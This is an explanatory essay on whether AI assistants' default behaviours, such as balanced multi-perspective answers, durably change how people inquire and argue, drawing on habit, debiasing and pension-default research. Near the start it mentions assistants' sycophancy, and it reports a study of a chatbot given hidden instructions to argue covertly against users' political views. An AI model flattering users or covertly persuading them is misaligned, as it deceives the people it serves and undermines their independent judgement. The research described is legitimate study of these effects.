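# Do AI Assistants' Default Behaviours Durably Change How People Inquire and Argue?

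## What the question asks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. An assistant's default behaviours are what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. One assistant may give a finished answer where another pushes back. Many lean towards sycophancy, which means affirming the user's views or conduct whether or not this is warranted. On contested questions, an assistant may follow a multi-perspective default, setting out several views without taking a side. Developers publish rules about this. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people who ask about politics should get balanced responses.

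The question is whether months of such replies change people's habits of inquiry and argument, meaning what they usually do, unprompted, when they seek information, test a belief, or make and answer a case. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this, which would randomly assign some people to use a multi-perspective assistant for many months and then have everyone manage without one. The available evidence is indirect, and much of the work is judging how closely it bears on the question.

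Suppose Ines follows a dispute over rent control in her city. Every few days for six months, she asks an AI assistant about it, and each reply gives three perspectives: tenants who fear eviction, landlords who say they will stop making repairs, and economists who worry about supply. In the seventh month, a colleague brings up rent control at lunch, when Ines isn't using the assistant. What does she do then that she would not have done if she had never read those replies?

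Ines is a plausible user, though a heavy one. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, Americans go to Claude for political information rather than recommendations, which fits her. Her persistence is less common. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an Anthropic count in which politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Most people would encounter the default much less than she does.

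### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Ines may do better or worse work while she is using the assistant, even if she herself hasn't changed. A letter to the council that she drafts with three perspectives on the screen will probably be fairer to landlords than one she writes alone. Salomon (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished changes in performance that occur only with the tool from more general changes that last longer. Research on generative AI has often blurred this distinction. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that was meant to measure student learning and reported a large gain in academic performance. They think the gain probably reflects success at the task in hand. Performance with the tool can even rise while performance without it falls. In *Dialogues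 with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants made large gains while they were talking to the AI, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over four weeks.

Ines may also have changed her mind about rent control. That would be a real effect, and it may last, but people can swap one conviction for its opposite and defend the new one exactly as they defended the old. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, measured opinion and manner of arguing separately. They had 83 people talk for about five minutes with a chatbot that argued both sides, opposed their views or reinforced them. Each participant then discussed the same topic by text with a person who followed a script to disagree with them. The opposing chatbot shifted the most opinions, 59% of its group compared with 31% of the balanced chatbot's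 group. Yet the opposing chatbot's group voiced agreement with their human partner in only 31% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 49% after the reinforcing one. The reinforcing group's higher rate of agreement is the statistically solid result, and a poll of opinions would have missed this difference in how people argued. A single session with GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, is no evidence about a seventh month of use, but it is the closest anyone has come to staging Ines's lunch.

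A carry-over effect is a change in behaviour that remains after the default or the assistant is gone. Ines might raise the landlords' case before her colleague does, on rent control or on a related question such as zoning. Or she might do worse than before, if she has come to rely on the assistant to supply the other side. Such losses can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people's performance dropped sharply once the AI was gone, after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes.

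The most ambitious claim is that assistants change people's thinking dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how they reason, such as openness to contrary evidence. To show such a change, Ines would have to behave differently when the subject is not rent control and no list of three camps comes to mind, for example in a family quarrel over her father's care or when reading a news story about a vaccine. Psychologists call this carry-over to new situations transfer. A disposition also differs from an ability, since Ines may be able to state the other side's best argument when a researcher asks but never think to do so at lunch.

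The question concerns only carry-over effects and changed dispositions. To count as durable, a change must last for weeks or months after the default is removed. A durable change could be unwelcome, like a habit of reciting three positions and stopping there.

### Why an assistant's default is unlike a pension default

The word "default" suggests a comparison with pensions, where defaults are known for their strong effects. When an employer enrols staff in a savings plan unless they opt out, many do nothing and so end up saving. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) treat this as a standard example of a nudge, a change in how options are presented that alters behaviour while leaving every option open. They expect behaviour to revert once the nudge is removed, because it works through inertia and does not change people's competence. They contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's own competence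 to decide and should therefore have lasting effects.

When an assistant gives Ines three perspectives on rent control by default, she still has to form her own view. The default changes what she reads, and it can affect what she says at lunch, with nothing to read, only if she has learned something from it. Inertia does play a part, since she could tell the assistant to give her a straight answer and probably never bothers. But inertia only explains why she keeps getting these replies, not how she would learn from them.

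Whether Ines learns anything from the reply depends on whether she weighs the opposing cases herself. By the time she starts to read, the assistant has found them, put them fairly and set them side by side. If she reads them as she would a menu, she has practised nothing. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe older research showing that people reason badly about, for instance, medical tests when the figures are given as probabilities, and much better when the same figures are given as natural frequencies (so many patients in every thousand). Changing the format helps with the problem on the page and is not meant to do more. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer instead taught people to turn probabilities into frequencies themselves, the skill showed no drop after 15 weeks. A multi-perspective reply looks much more like the improved format than like the lesson.

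That is an argument by analogy, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff themselves allow for the opposite result. In their view, a nudge that acts on someone daily or for years may produce routines that survive its removal, and whether it does is an empirical question. Getting replies every few days for six months is at least that kind of repetition.

### Rival hypotheses

Users may learn the pattern by example. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* that people can adopt a way of thinking from a machine and keep it. Their puzzle rewarded players who accepted early losses, which people dislike doing, and only one of 600 participants in all-human groups discovered the winning strategy. In 15 other groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had found the strategy through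 training. Players in the next generation chose someone to watch, copied that player's moves, tried the puzzle themselves and then served as models for the generation after them. In nine of the 15 groups, people kept using the strategy in every later generation, after the machines had gone.

Brinkmann and colleagues set three conditions for such a shift. People must seldom find the strategy alone, be able to learn it, and be able to see that it improves their results. People can learn to set out the other side's case, but it is doubtful that they would see the benefit, because the players saw scores and nobody gets a score for a conversation over lunch. The players also had to copy each move and then play, whereas Ines only has to scroll. People do seem to pick up individual words without trying, though a word is very different from a method of weighing evidence. *Empirical evidence of Large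 Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", had a measurable influence on speech in a collection of 1.4 million podcast episodes.

Another possibility is that users let the assistant do the work and lose practice at it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an extreme form of this, in which a person adopts a belief because of the system's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time and across contexts. A balanced reply doesn't give Ines a single belief to adopt, but she could still rely on the assistant to search for objections and decide which three views deserve consideration.

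Experiments with puzzles give this hypothesis some support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the help stopped. Their skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they had kept up than to how often they had asked for help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also suggests that what people learned depended on how they and the assistant divided the reasoning. Both findings are correlations, and people who rely most on help may already differ from the rest. But AI use does not always lead to a loss of practice. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a study in which off-the-shelf AI raised undergraduates' scores on tests they took without it. The gain was still there a week later, and it was larger for students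 who had used the AI to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them.

Users may also ignore the pattern. Velez and colleagues ran a chatbot that slipped arguments about one economic policy into everyday conversations. Participants whose earlier chats gave it the most opportunities to do this went on to have more than twice as many of these persuasive conversations as those whose chats gave it the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more than the others' did. The parallel with Ines is loose because the chatbot's arguments were passing remarks, typically about 54 words in a conversation about something else, while the three perspectives are the answer she asked for.

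Users may also switch to an assistant that suits them before they have used the default for six months. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 US adults choose between two fact-checking chatbots after showing them examples of the news outlets each one drew on. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The study offered no balanced chatbot, so the figures show a preference for like-minded sources but not how many people would leave an even-handed assistant they already had.

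Assistants could affect different people in different ways. If some users learn and others lose practice, a researcher may find an average change close to zero and wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

### Reading the numbers

Asking people which assistant they use and how they argue would not separate these hypotheses, because people who like balanced answers probably keep the assistants that give them, and may have been fair-minded all along. Randomisation removes this problem. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including unmeasured traits. People may also change during the study for other reasons, such as rising rents or an election, so a control group goes through the same period without the treatment.

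Velez and colleagues tested both hidden and open persuasion. They gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to a purpose-built chatbot. They then randomly assigned some of them to spend eight weeks with a version that had hidden instructions to argue against the voter's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version for those eight weeks, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

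Researchers compare results across questionnaires by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Men's heights have an SD of around 7 centimetres, so these effects would correspond to height differences of about 2 millimetres and 2.5 centimetres. The undergraduates' gain on unaided tests was 0.27 SD.

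The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received the treatment. Many did not. In 40% of cases the chatbot never brought up basic income, although the researchers had added features to the platform to create more openings. Excluding those people would bias the comparison, because people who chat about work and money differ from people who do not. Instead, the researchers divided 0.034 by 0.51, because assignment had raised the share of people who encountered a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. The result is just under 0.07, the estimated effect on the people the treatment reached. This assumes that the hidden instructions affected people only through conversations containing such an argument.

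Both figures are useful for a default. The intent-to-treat effect includes users who skim the replies or switch to another assistant, so a developer can use it to see how the default affects everyone who receives it. The larger figure is closer to the replies' effect on someone like Ines, who keeps reading them.

Neither figure shows whether an effect lasts, because the final survey opened before the eight weeks had ended. A smaller test in the same project did check whether an effect lasted. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable account and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later 0.101 SD remained. That change was durable, but it was a change in opinion, and habits of argument may take far longer to form and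 to fade. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Long-term Measurements* that controlled trials of human-AI interaction typically last only weeks, partly because participants drop out of longer ones.

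## What habit psychology predicts

Psychologists use "habit" to mean a response, learned by repetition, that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. In the phrase "habits of inquiry and argument", the word has its broader everyday sense of anything a person usually does. Most of what psychologists know about how long habits take to form, and what ends them, concerns the narrower kind. So before applying their timings to Ines, we need to identify which part of her behaviour could become a habit in that narrower sense.

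### How a habit forms

*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) sets out the usual account of how habits form. When a person repeats a rewarding action in the same setting, each repetition strengthens the link in memory between the action and whatever was reliably present, such as a place, a time of day or the preceding action. Eventually the setting alone brings the action to mind, even if the person no longer wants the reward. They can still override the habit, given enough time and motivation.

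In one experiment at a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. People with weaker habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale. The researchers then served popcorn in a darkened meeting room where people were watching music videos. Everyone there ate more fresh popcorn than stale, so the strong habit had depended on being at the cinema.

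Some psychologists reject this account and hold that all behaviour serves a goal. On their view, the people eating stale popcorn may have valued it as part of an evening out. Wood and colleagues reply that a critic can always propose another unmeasured goal after the fact, so no experiment could refute the objection.

Habits are slow to change as well as slow to form. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) argue that habits barely shift when people's goals change or when they occasionally act differently. Carden and Wood (2018) describe a computer game in which players practised the steps of a recipe. Those who had best learned the sequence kept to it even when they wanted to add a new ingredient. A change of surroundings disrupts habits more. Among students who moved to a new university, those who could exercise in the same kind of place as before, such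 as an indoor track, kept exercising whatever their intentions. If the setting had changed, only students with strong intentions continued.

Ines's six months with the assistant meet the conditions for forming a habit. A question about rent control comes up, she opens the assistant, and she gets a clear answer. But she is repeatedly asking and reading, not making the landlords' case, so on this account she is most likely to form a habit of consulting the assistant.

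### How long it takes

The best-known timings come from *How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010). The researchers asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a new healthy behaviour and do it every day for 84 days in response to the same daily event. Some ate fruit with lunch, and others went running before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated how far they did it "without thinking" and how hard they would find it not to do. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 42 for automaticity, the degree to which a behaviour happens without intention, effort or attention.

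They expected early repetitions to add more than later ones, so they fitted each person's scores to a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

A(t) = a − b·exp(−ct)

Here A(t) is the automaticity score on day t, a is the plateau, b is the distance between the starting score and the plateau, and c sets how fast the gap closes. Since the curve never quite reaches its plateau, the researchers measured the time to reach 95% of the plateau. The median was 66 days and the range was 18 to 254.

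That median describes only 39 of the 96 volunteers. Fourteen dropped out. Of the remaining 82, the software could not fit the curve for 12 and produced a flat line, meaning no increase, for another eight. It fit the curve for the other 62, but 23 of those fits were poor or gave implausibly high or low plateaus. Some of the people left out may have needed longer. The Behavioral Scientist's *How Long Does It Take to Form a Habit?* points out that even for the 39, any estimate beyond day 84 extends the curve past the end of the data.

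For example, if a = 35, b = 28 and c = 0.042, which are close to the medians for the 39, the score starts at 35 − 28 = 7. It reaches 95% of the plateau, or 33.25, when 28·exp(−0.042t) has shrunk to 1.75, at t = ln(16)/0.042, or about day 66. The score is 23.4 on day 21, about 67% of the plateau, and 32.3 on day 56, about 92%. An eight-week trial would therefore capture most of the rise if people performed the behaviour every day.

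People do not argue about rent control every day. Suppose someone disagrees with Ines about a contested question once a fortnight, and each time she raises the other side's case. If the curve depends on repetition, t should count occasions instead of days. Sixty-six occasions would take 924 days, or about two and a half years. After six months she would have had 13 occasions and reached a score of 18.8, about 54% of the plateau. Lally and colleagues judged that anyone whose plateau was below 21 had not formed a habit. Ines would pass 21 on the seventeenth occasion, nearly eight months after she began.

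Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that Ines loses nothing in the two weeks between occasions. Lally and colleagues found that missing a single day lowered the automaticity score by only 0.29 points, but they also cite earlier research in which people who missed a whole week of exercise were less likely to keep it up. An older, more lenient rule of thumb counts a behaviour as habitual once someone has done it at least ten times and at least twice a month, which Ines would manage in under five months. Lally and colleagues' data suggest that full automaticity takes much longer.

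If she consults the assistant every three days, she does so about 61 times in six months, enough to reach 94% of the plateau on the same curve. By then, her habit of asking the assistant could be almost fully formed while her habit of raising the other side's case is only half formed.

Other studies do little to refine these figures. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants and found only four that timed habit formation. The median was 59 days in a study of healthy eating and 66 in Lally and colleagues' study. In a study of daily stretching, the mean was 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. In the fourth study, participants' own estimates averaged 91 days. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days, and only 23% of participants in the healthy-eating study reached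 the threshold for a habit. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias.

All 20 studies concerned health behaviours such as flossing, drinking water and taking vitamins. Reynolds (2025) notes in *How to make a habit stick* that, even among these, simple repetitive behaviours became habits more often than complex ones such as keeping to a healthy diet. Considering an opposing argument is more complex than any of these behaviours.

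### Can thinking be a habit?

William James thought that people form habits of thinking as well as acting. In a passage that Wood and colleagues quote, he wrote that frequent repetition leaves people "automatically prompted to think, feel, or do" what they are used to. Bas Verplanken, a psychologist who helped devise the questionnaire that Lally and colleagues adapted, has studied mental habits directly, with negative thinking about oneself as his main example. He distinguishes what people think from how the thoughts arrive, and treats the thinking as habitual when the thoughts are frequent, unintended, and hard to stop.

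A thought such as "I always get this wrong" can recur in the same words for years. But the case against a rent cap has little in common with the case against a new vaccine, and someone has to work out each one. Lally and colleagues report that Verplanken also found that, after the same number of repetitions, a simple behaviour scores higher as a habit than a complex one.

Research on exercise distinguishes starting a behaviour by habit from carrying it out by habit. Finishing a morning coffee may prompt someone to start a workout without deliberation, but the workout will still take effort. Similarly, a disagreement might come to prompt Ines to ask herself what the other side would say. Asking this could plausibly become a habit because it is one short step that is the same every time. Answering takes knowledge and thought, and she may have no answer on an unfamiliar subject.

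An even simpler response could become automatic first. Many balanced replies start with a statement that people disagree, and Ines could learn to repeat it on cue without considering anyone's argument. Her colleagues might mistake this habit for open-mindedness.

Psychologists who study open-mindedness describe something more demanding. Jonathan Baron uses the term "actively open-minded thinking" for looking for evidence against a view one favours and weighing it fairly. This is more like a goal than a habit, because it calls for different questions on different subjects. Wood and colleagues write that a goal can bring many different actions to mind, while a habit brings up a specific one. They describe an experiment in which the correct choices in a task changed several times without warning. People whom the researchers had subtly prompted to think about achievement adapted, while the others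 kept making choices that had worked before.

If a multi-perspective default makes people more open-minded by changing their goals, the 66-day curve does not show how long that takes, because people can adopt or drop a goal in one conversation.

### Reasoning as a skill

Weighing opposing views may also be a skill that improves with practice. The most relevant evidence comes from debiasing training, which teaches people to avoid common errors of judgement. One such error is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs. A closely related error is myside bias, the tendency to produce and favour arguments for one's own side.

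*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of training. In the first experiment, 243 people either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them, but the players also learned how biased their own decisions in the game had been and worked through practice problems. Eight weeks later, 196 of them took another version of the bias test. The game reduced confirmation bias with an effect size of 1.09 immediately and 0.58 after eight weeks, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. The players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, with an effect size of 0.65 after eight weeks.

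These effect sizes compare people's scores before and after training, so they are not equivalent to the differences between groups in the persuasion trial described earlier. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. The gap between the game and the video is still informative, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Ines, who only has to read, is closer to the people who watched the video. But the video had a narrator who named the error and told viewers what to do about it, unlike a reply about rent control.

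People who do well on a test of bias may not apply the lesson when nobody is testing them. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) examined this with graduate business students in Paris, who played a debiasing detective game either before or after a class exercise. In the exercise, 290 students decided whether a racing team should compete despite the risk of engine failure. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and racing is the wrong choice. Nobody told the students that the exercise was connected to the game. Of those who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. The article originally described this as a 29% reduction, but its current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. Students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier did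 not do significantly worse than those who had trained 11 days earlier.

The students chose their own training dates, so more careful thinkers may have signed up early. The trained group did score higher on a short test of reflection, but the difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores.

The students' written reasons bear more directly on Ines than their decisions do. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference could easily be chance. The training seems to have made them less inclined to argue for the tempting option, but no better at arguing against it. Ines would need to produce the opposing case to raise the landlords' worries before her colleague did.

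Reviewers are sceptical of the field as a whole. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training or observed them in realistic situations unlike the training. They found 12, only one of which tested transfer to such situations, and concluded that too little evidence shows that training substantially improves real-life decisions. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials among students. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias.

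A longer course has since produced a larger and more durable effect. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared undergraduates in a semester-long critical thinking class with others in different philosophy classes, 397 students in all. The instructors first got students to commit to a rule in an easy case, such as not concluding that chocolate causes acne from one chocolate bar and one outbreak. For the rest of the semester, they presented harder cases in which students were likely to overlook the rule. By the end, the class had reduced four of the five biases it targeted by more than 0.8 SD, and the improvement was still there 16 months later on new questions. Students were grouped by enrolment rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The follow-up was also a survey, so it tested how students reason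 about a problem they are given, not whether they notice one by themselves.

Bishop and colleagues designed the class around simple rules, concrete examples, and plenty of practice with feedback. Ines's assistant gives her far more concrete examples than a detective game could. She gets practice and feedback only if she writes out the opposing case herself and asks the assistant to criticise it.

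### After the default is gone

Ines loses the default when she is without the assistant, as she is at lunch, or when the developer changes how it answers.

If she has learned a link between a cue and a response, her behaviour will depend on which cues remain. She has never practised anything at the lunch table, so the cinema experiment suggests that little will change there. If disagreement has become a cue, she will most likely reach for her phone. If the assistant begins to give one-sided answers, she will probably keep consulting it. In an experiment that Wood and colleagues recount, rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing after they had stopped valuing the food. Frequent Facebook users posted less after the company changed the site in 2008, so redesigning the assistant might break her routine.

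Ines may still have acquired the habit of asking herself what the other side would say. If so, she should do it most reliably when tired or rushed, because fatigue and time pressure interfere with deliberate thought but leave habits largely intact. In one experiment, people practised pressing a particular key for each of several unfamiliar letters. They easily learned a new set of keys afterwards, but reverted to the old ones when they had to respond quickly. The habit should also fade slowly, even if she never uses the assistant again.

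Unlike a habit, a practised skill should suffer when Ines is tired, because working out the landlords' case takes effort. She should do it best when someone asks her to. The skill could carry over to zoning or vaccines, particularly if she has practised on varied subjects. It should weaken over the following months if she doesn't use it, as the detective game's effect on confirmation bias did. These predictions assume that she did some of the work herself, for instance by guessing the objections before reading them. If she did none of it, she has gained no new skill, and her old one may have weakened.

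Ines may instead have learned a norm, an idea of what people expect from a reasonable person in a discussion. Dozens of courteous replies that present several sides could persuade her that it is unfair to argue for one side without mentioning the others. This explanation is more speculative, but it leads to different predictions. She could apply a norm to a new subject straight away, with no stable cue and little practice. But she would follow it only where she thought people expected it, so she might be even-handed with her colleague and one-sided at a tenants' meeting. If her friends or her next assistant argued bluntly for one side, she might abandon the norm within weeks.

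## How long the effects of defaults last outside AI

Economists have studied defaults for more than 20 years, mostly in retirement saving, where payroll and tax records let them track the same workers from job to job. Pension defaults work differently from an assistant's, so the size of their effects is a poor guide to what would happen to Ines. But these records show how long people can stay with a default and what they do once it stops.

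### Why people stay with a default

Leaving a default takes effort, because an employee has to find out how to change it, decide what to choose instead, and get round to doing it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, cite a survey at a large US employer in which 68% of employees thought they were saving too little. About a quarter planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through. Another employer stopped requiring new staff to choose a savings rate by a deadline and let them sign up whenever they liked. Participation then took two and a half years to reach the level it had previously reached in three months. Most of these employees apparently wanted to save but kept putting it off.

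Economists call this effort a switching cost, and it includes the thinking as well as the paperwork. People might also stay with a default because they take it as advice, assuming that whoever set it had good reasons. Or they might judge the alternatives against it, so that saving more than the default rate feels like a loss of take-home pay.

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested several explanations with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Everyone received a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set their starting contribution at either 5% of their monthly pay or nothing, and they could change the rate by calling, texting or visiting the personnel office. Two months later, those who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing. The lottery also decided how much the company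 would add to each person's savings, and the default had about the same effect as a promise to add 50%.

Employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate, so they had no reason to read it as the company's advice. Forgetfulness doesn't explain much either. When the researchers texted employees a reminder of their rate and how to change it, only six of 224 changed it. A consultation that helped employees calculate what they would save at different rates prompted 54 of 469 to switch. Employees who gave more weight to the present than to the future in the researchers' tests were also more likely to keep their starting rate. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that most of the default's effect came from procrastination and the mental effort of making a plan.

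*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) also favours switching costs. Suppose an employer raises its default from 3% of pay to 6%. An employee who would ideally save 1% may have stayed at 3% because the difference wasn't worth the trouble of switching. At 6% the difference is large enough, so she switches to 1%. If people treated the default as a reference point, the increase should have the opposite effect, because saving 4% or 5% would no longer feel like a sacrifice. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* reports that, in 101 US plans that raised their defaults, an increase of three percentage points reduced participation by 1.7 points. It also raised, by 3.4 points, the share of employees who saved something but less than the old default. Both results fit switching costs and count against a reference point.

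The explanations differ in whether a default's effect could last after the default is gone. Switching costs only explain why people stay with a default, so they give no reason to expect a lasting change. Advice could have a lasting effect, because someone who has concluded that 5% is a sensible rate may still think so in her next job. A reference point could too, if it still shapes her sense of what is normal. Similarly, the assistant's default could affect what Ines says at lunch if she took its replies as advice on how to discuss politics, or if one-sided talk now strikes her as incomplete. The savings evidence is strongest for switching costs, but it doesn't rule out that Ines took the assistant's style as advice, because the style wasn't assigned by a lottery, which would have shown her it was arbitrary.

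### While the default is in force

Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased participation in retirement plans. At one large US company, according to Beshears and colleagues, it raised the share of recent hires in the plan from 37% to 86%. At other employers, participation was still 31 to 34 percentage points higher after three years. Many people also keep the contribution rate their employer chose. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* reviews earlier research in which 22% to 72% of employees were still contributing at the default rate after periods of up to five years.

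The effects look much smaller when researchers measure how much money people accumulate instead of how many join a savings plan. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in employees' savings rates, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases raised it by 0.2%. These figures assume that people who leave their firm move to similar plans and behave the same way there. Laibson told PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, that such policies were good for workers overall but were "not producing long-run wealth formation".

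In Beshears and colleagues' analysis of the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, projecting from employees' first year with the company suggests that the policy raised saving by 2.2% of pay. Counting the first five years reduces this to 1.8%, because people who have to sign up themselves gradually catch up. Some employees also leave before they have worked long enough to keep all of their employer's contributions, which lowers the gain to 1.5%. The biggest drop, to 0.6%, comes from people withdrawing their savings when they change jobs. Across the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

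Many employees opted out of the automatic increases, which weakened their effect. At the five firms that had them, only 40% of the employees still working there accepted the first increase. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, at around 60%, so the five firms may not be typical. But Choi and colleagues estimate that even at that rate, the increases would have added only modestly to saving.

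Choukhmane found a similar pattern in data from more than 100 US plans and a representative panel of UK workers. The gains from automatic enrolment were large after 12 months and modest after 36. In an earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019) compared employees hired before and after 34 US firms introduced automatic enrolment. After three years, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed as much in total as the median employee who was enrolled automatically. Among those who saved least, employees enrolled automatically had still contributed more.

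This catching up also lowers the estimate of how strong inertia is. Economists had put the cost of leaving a default at $1,000 or more, because people who didn't sign up seemed to be giving up a lot of employer contributions. But someone who saves nothing in her first year and 6% in her second can collect about as much from her employer as someone who saves 3% in both. After allowing for this, Choukhmane found that a switching cost of about $250 was enough to explain what people did.

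Catching up has a counterpart in Ines's conversations, though withdrawals and lost employer contributions have no obvious one. People whose assistants give them one-sided answers may still hear the landlords' case eventually, from a newspaper or a neighbour. If researchers compared them with users like Ines after three months, they might find a clear difference and mistake it for a durable change, even if it would disappear within three years as the others caught up.

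### After the default ends

People can stay with a default for years and still learn little from it. In 2012 the UK began requiring employers to enrol workers in workplace pensions automatically, starting with the largest employers. For several years, some workers therefore moved from a firm that had enrolled them automatically to a smaller one where they had to sign up. Choukhmane compared them with workers who joined similar firms from employers that had not enrolled them automatically. If automatic enrolment had created a habit of saving, the workers who had experienced it should have been more likely to sign up. Instead, they were 12.8 percentage points less likely to do so, and their contributions were lower by 0.55% of pay.

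Choukhmane favours the explanation that these workers had already saved more and so had less need to save in the new job. But some may have been waiting for the law to reach their new employer. The gap in participation was about 19 percentage points where the employer was due to start automatic enrolment within a year, compared with 7.5 elsewhere, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether workers were waiting. If they were, the default had a lasting effect, because they had come to expect someone else to act for them. A user who relied on an assistant to supply the other side of every argument would be in a similar position.

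By contrast, *Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (Willingham, 2024) found that part of a default's effect lasted after American workers moved to jobs without it. Several US states run retirement accounts in which employers without their own plan enrol staff automatically, and workers keep the same account when they change jobs. The study used tax records from five of these states to follow workers who moved to a firm outside the scheme. Having been in the scheme made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to be saving for retirement, while only about 6% of people outside it were saving. The increase was roughly a fifth of the scheme's effect on participation while they were in it. Their contributions no longer clustered around the default rate, which suggests that they were choosing their own amounts.

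They also withdrew more, so their net saving hardly changed. People leaving ordinary workplace plans often run down their savings, and Willingham thinks these workers did not because their accounts were portable. If so, part of what lasted was an open account that made further saving easier. The study's results also depend on the assumption that workers' moves between firms were unrelated to their plans to save.

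The Afghan experiment avoids that problem because a lottery decided whether each employee's default contribution was 5% or zero. After six months, Roshan stopped adding money to employees' savings and asked each of them to decide, with no default, whether to continue saving. Half of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. Among employees the company had never offered extra money, the figures were 50% and 34%.

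Employees who had started at 5% also scored 0.14 SD higher on the perceived importance of saving and 0.11 SD higher on feelings of financial security. They were less likely to say that they were too short of money to save, and Blumenstock and colleagues suggest that some had discovered they could afford it. They caution that continued saving need not be a habit, since employees may have learned how much they could comfortably put aside. The offer of extra money had a similar effect on the final decision, so the effect may have come from the experience of saving, whether the default or the money led people to start.

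The company's records cover another 18 months. Participation fell steeply at first, but participation and balances both stayed higher among those who had started at 5%. This is weaker evidence of lasting change than it appears, because anyone who chose to continue only had to decide once, to set up another automatic deduction, and may then have left it in place out of inertia. Ines, by contrast, would have to decide again every time someone disagreed with her.

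### The same choice a second time

Some experiments have tested repeated choices more directly. In *I'm still standing*, Venema, Kroese and de Ridder (2018) changed the default height of adjustable desks at a government organisation from sitting to standing for two weeks, and counted how many people were standing before, during and after the change. *The Effects of Nudges* (Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse, 2021) reports that the effect was weaker but still noticeable two months later. But observers cannot tell from such counts whether the same people kept standing.

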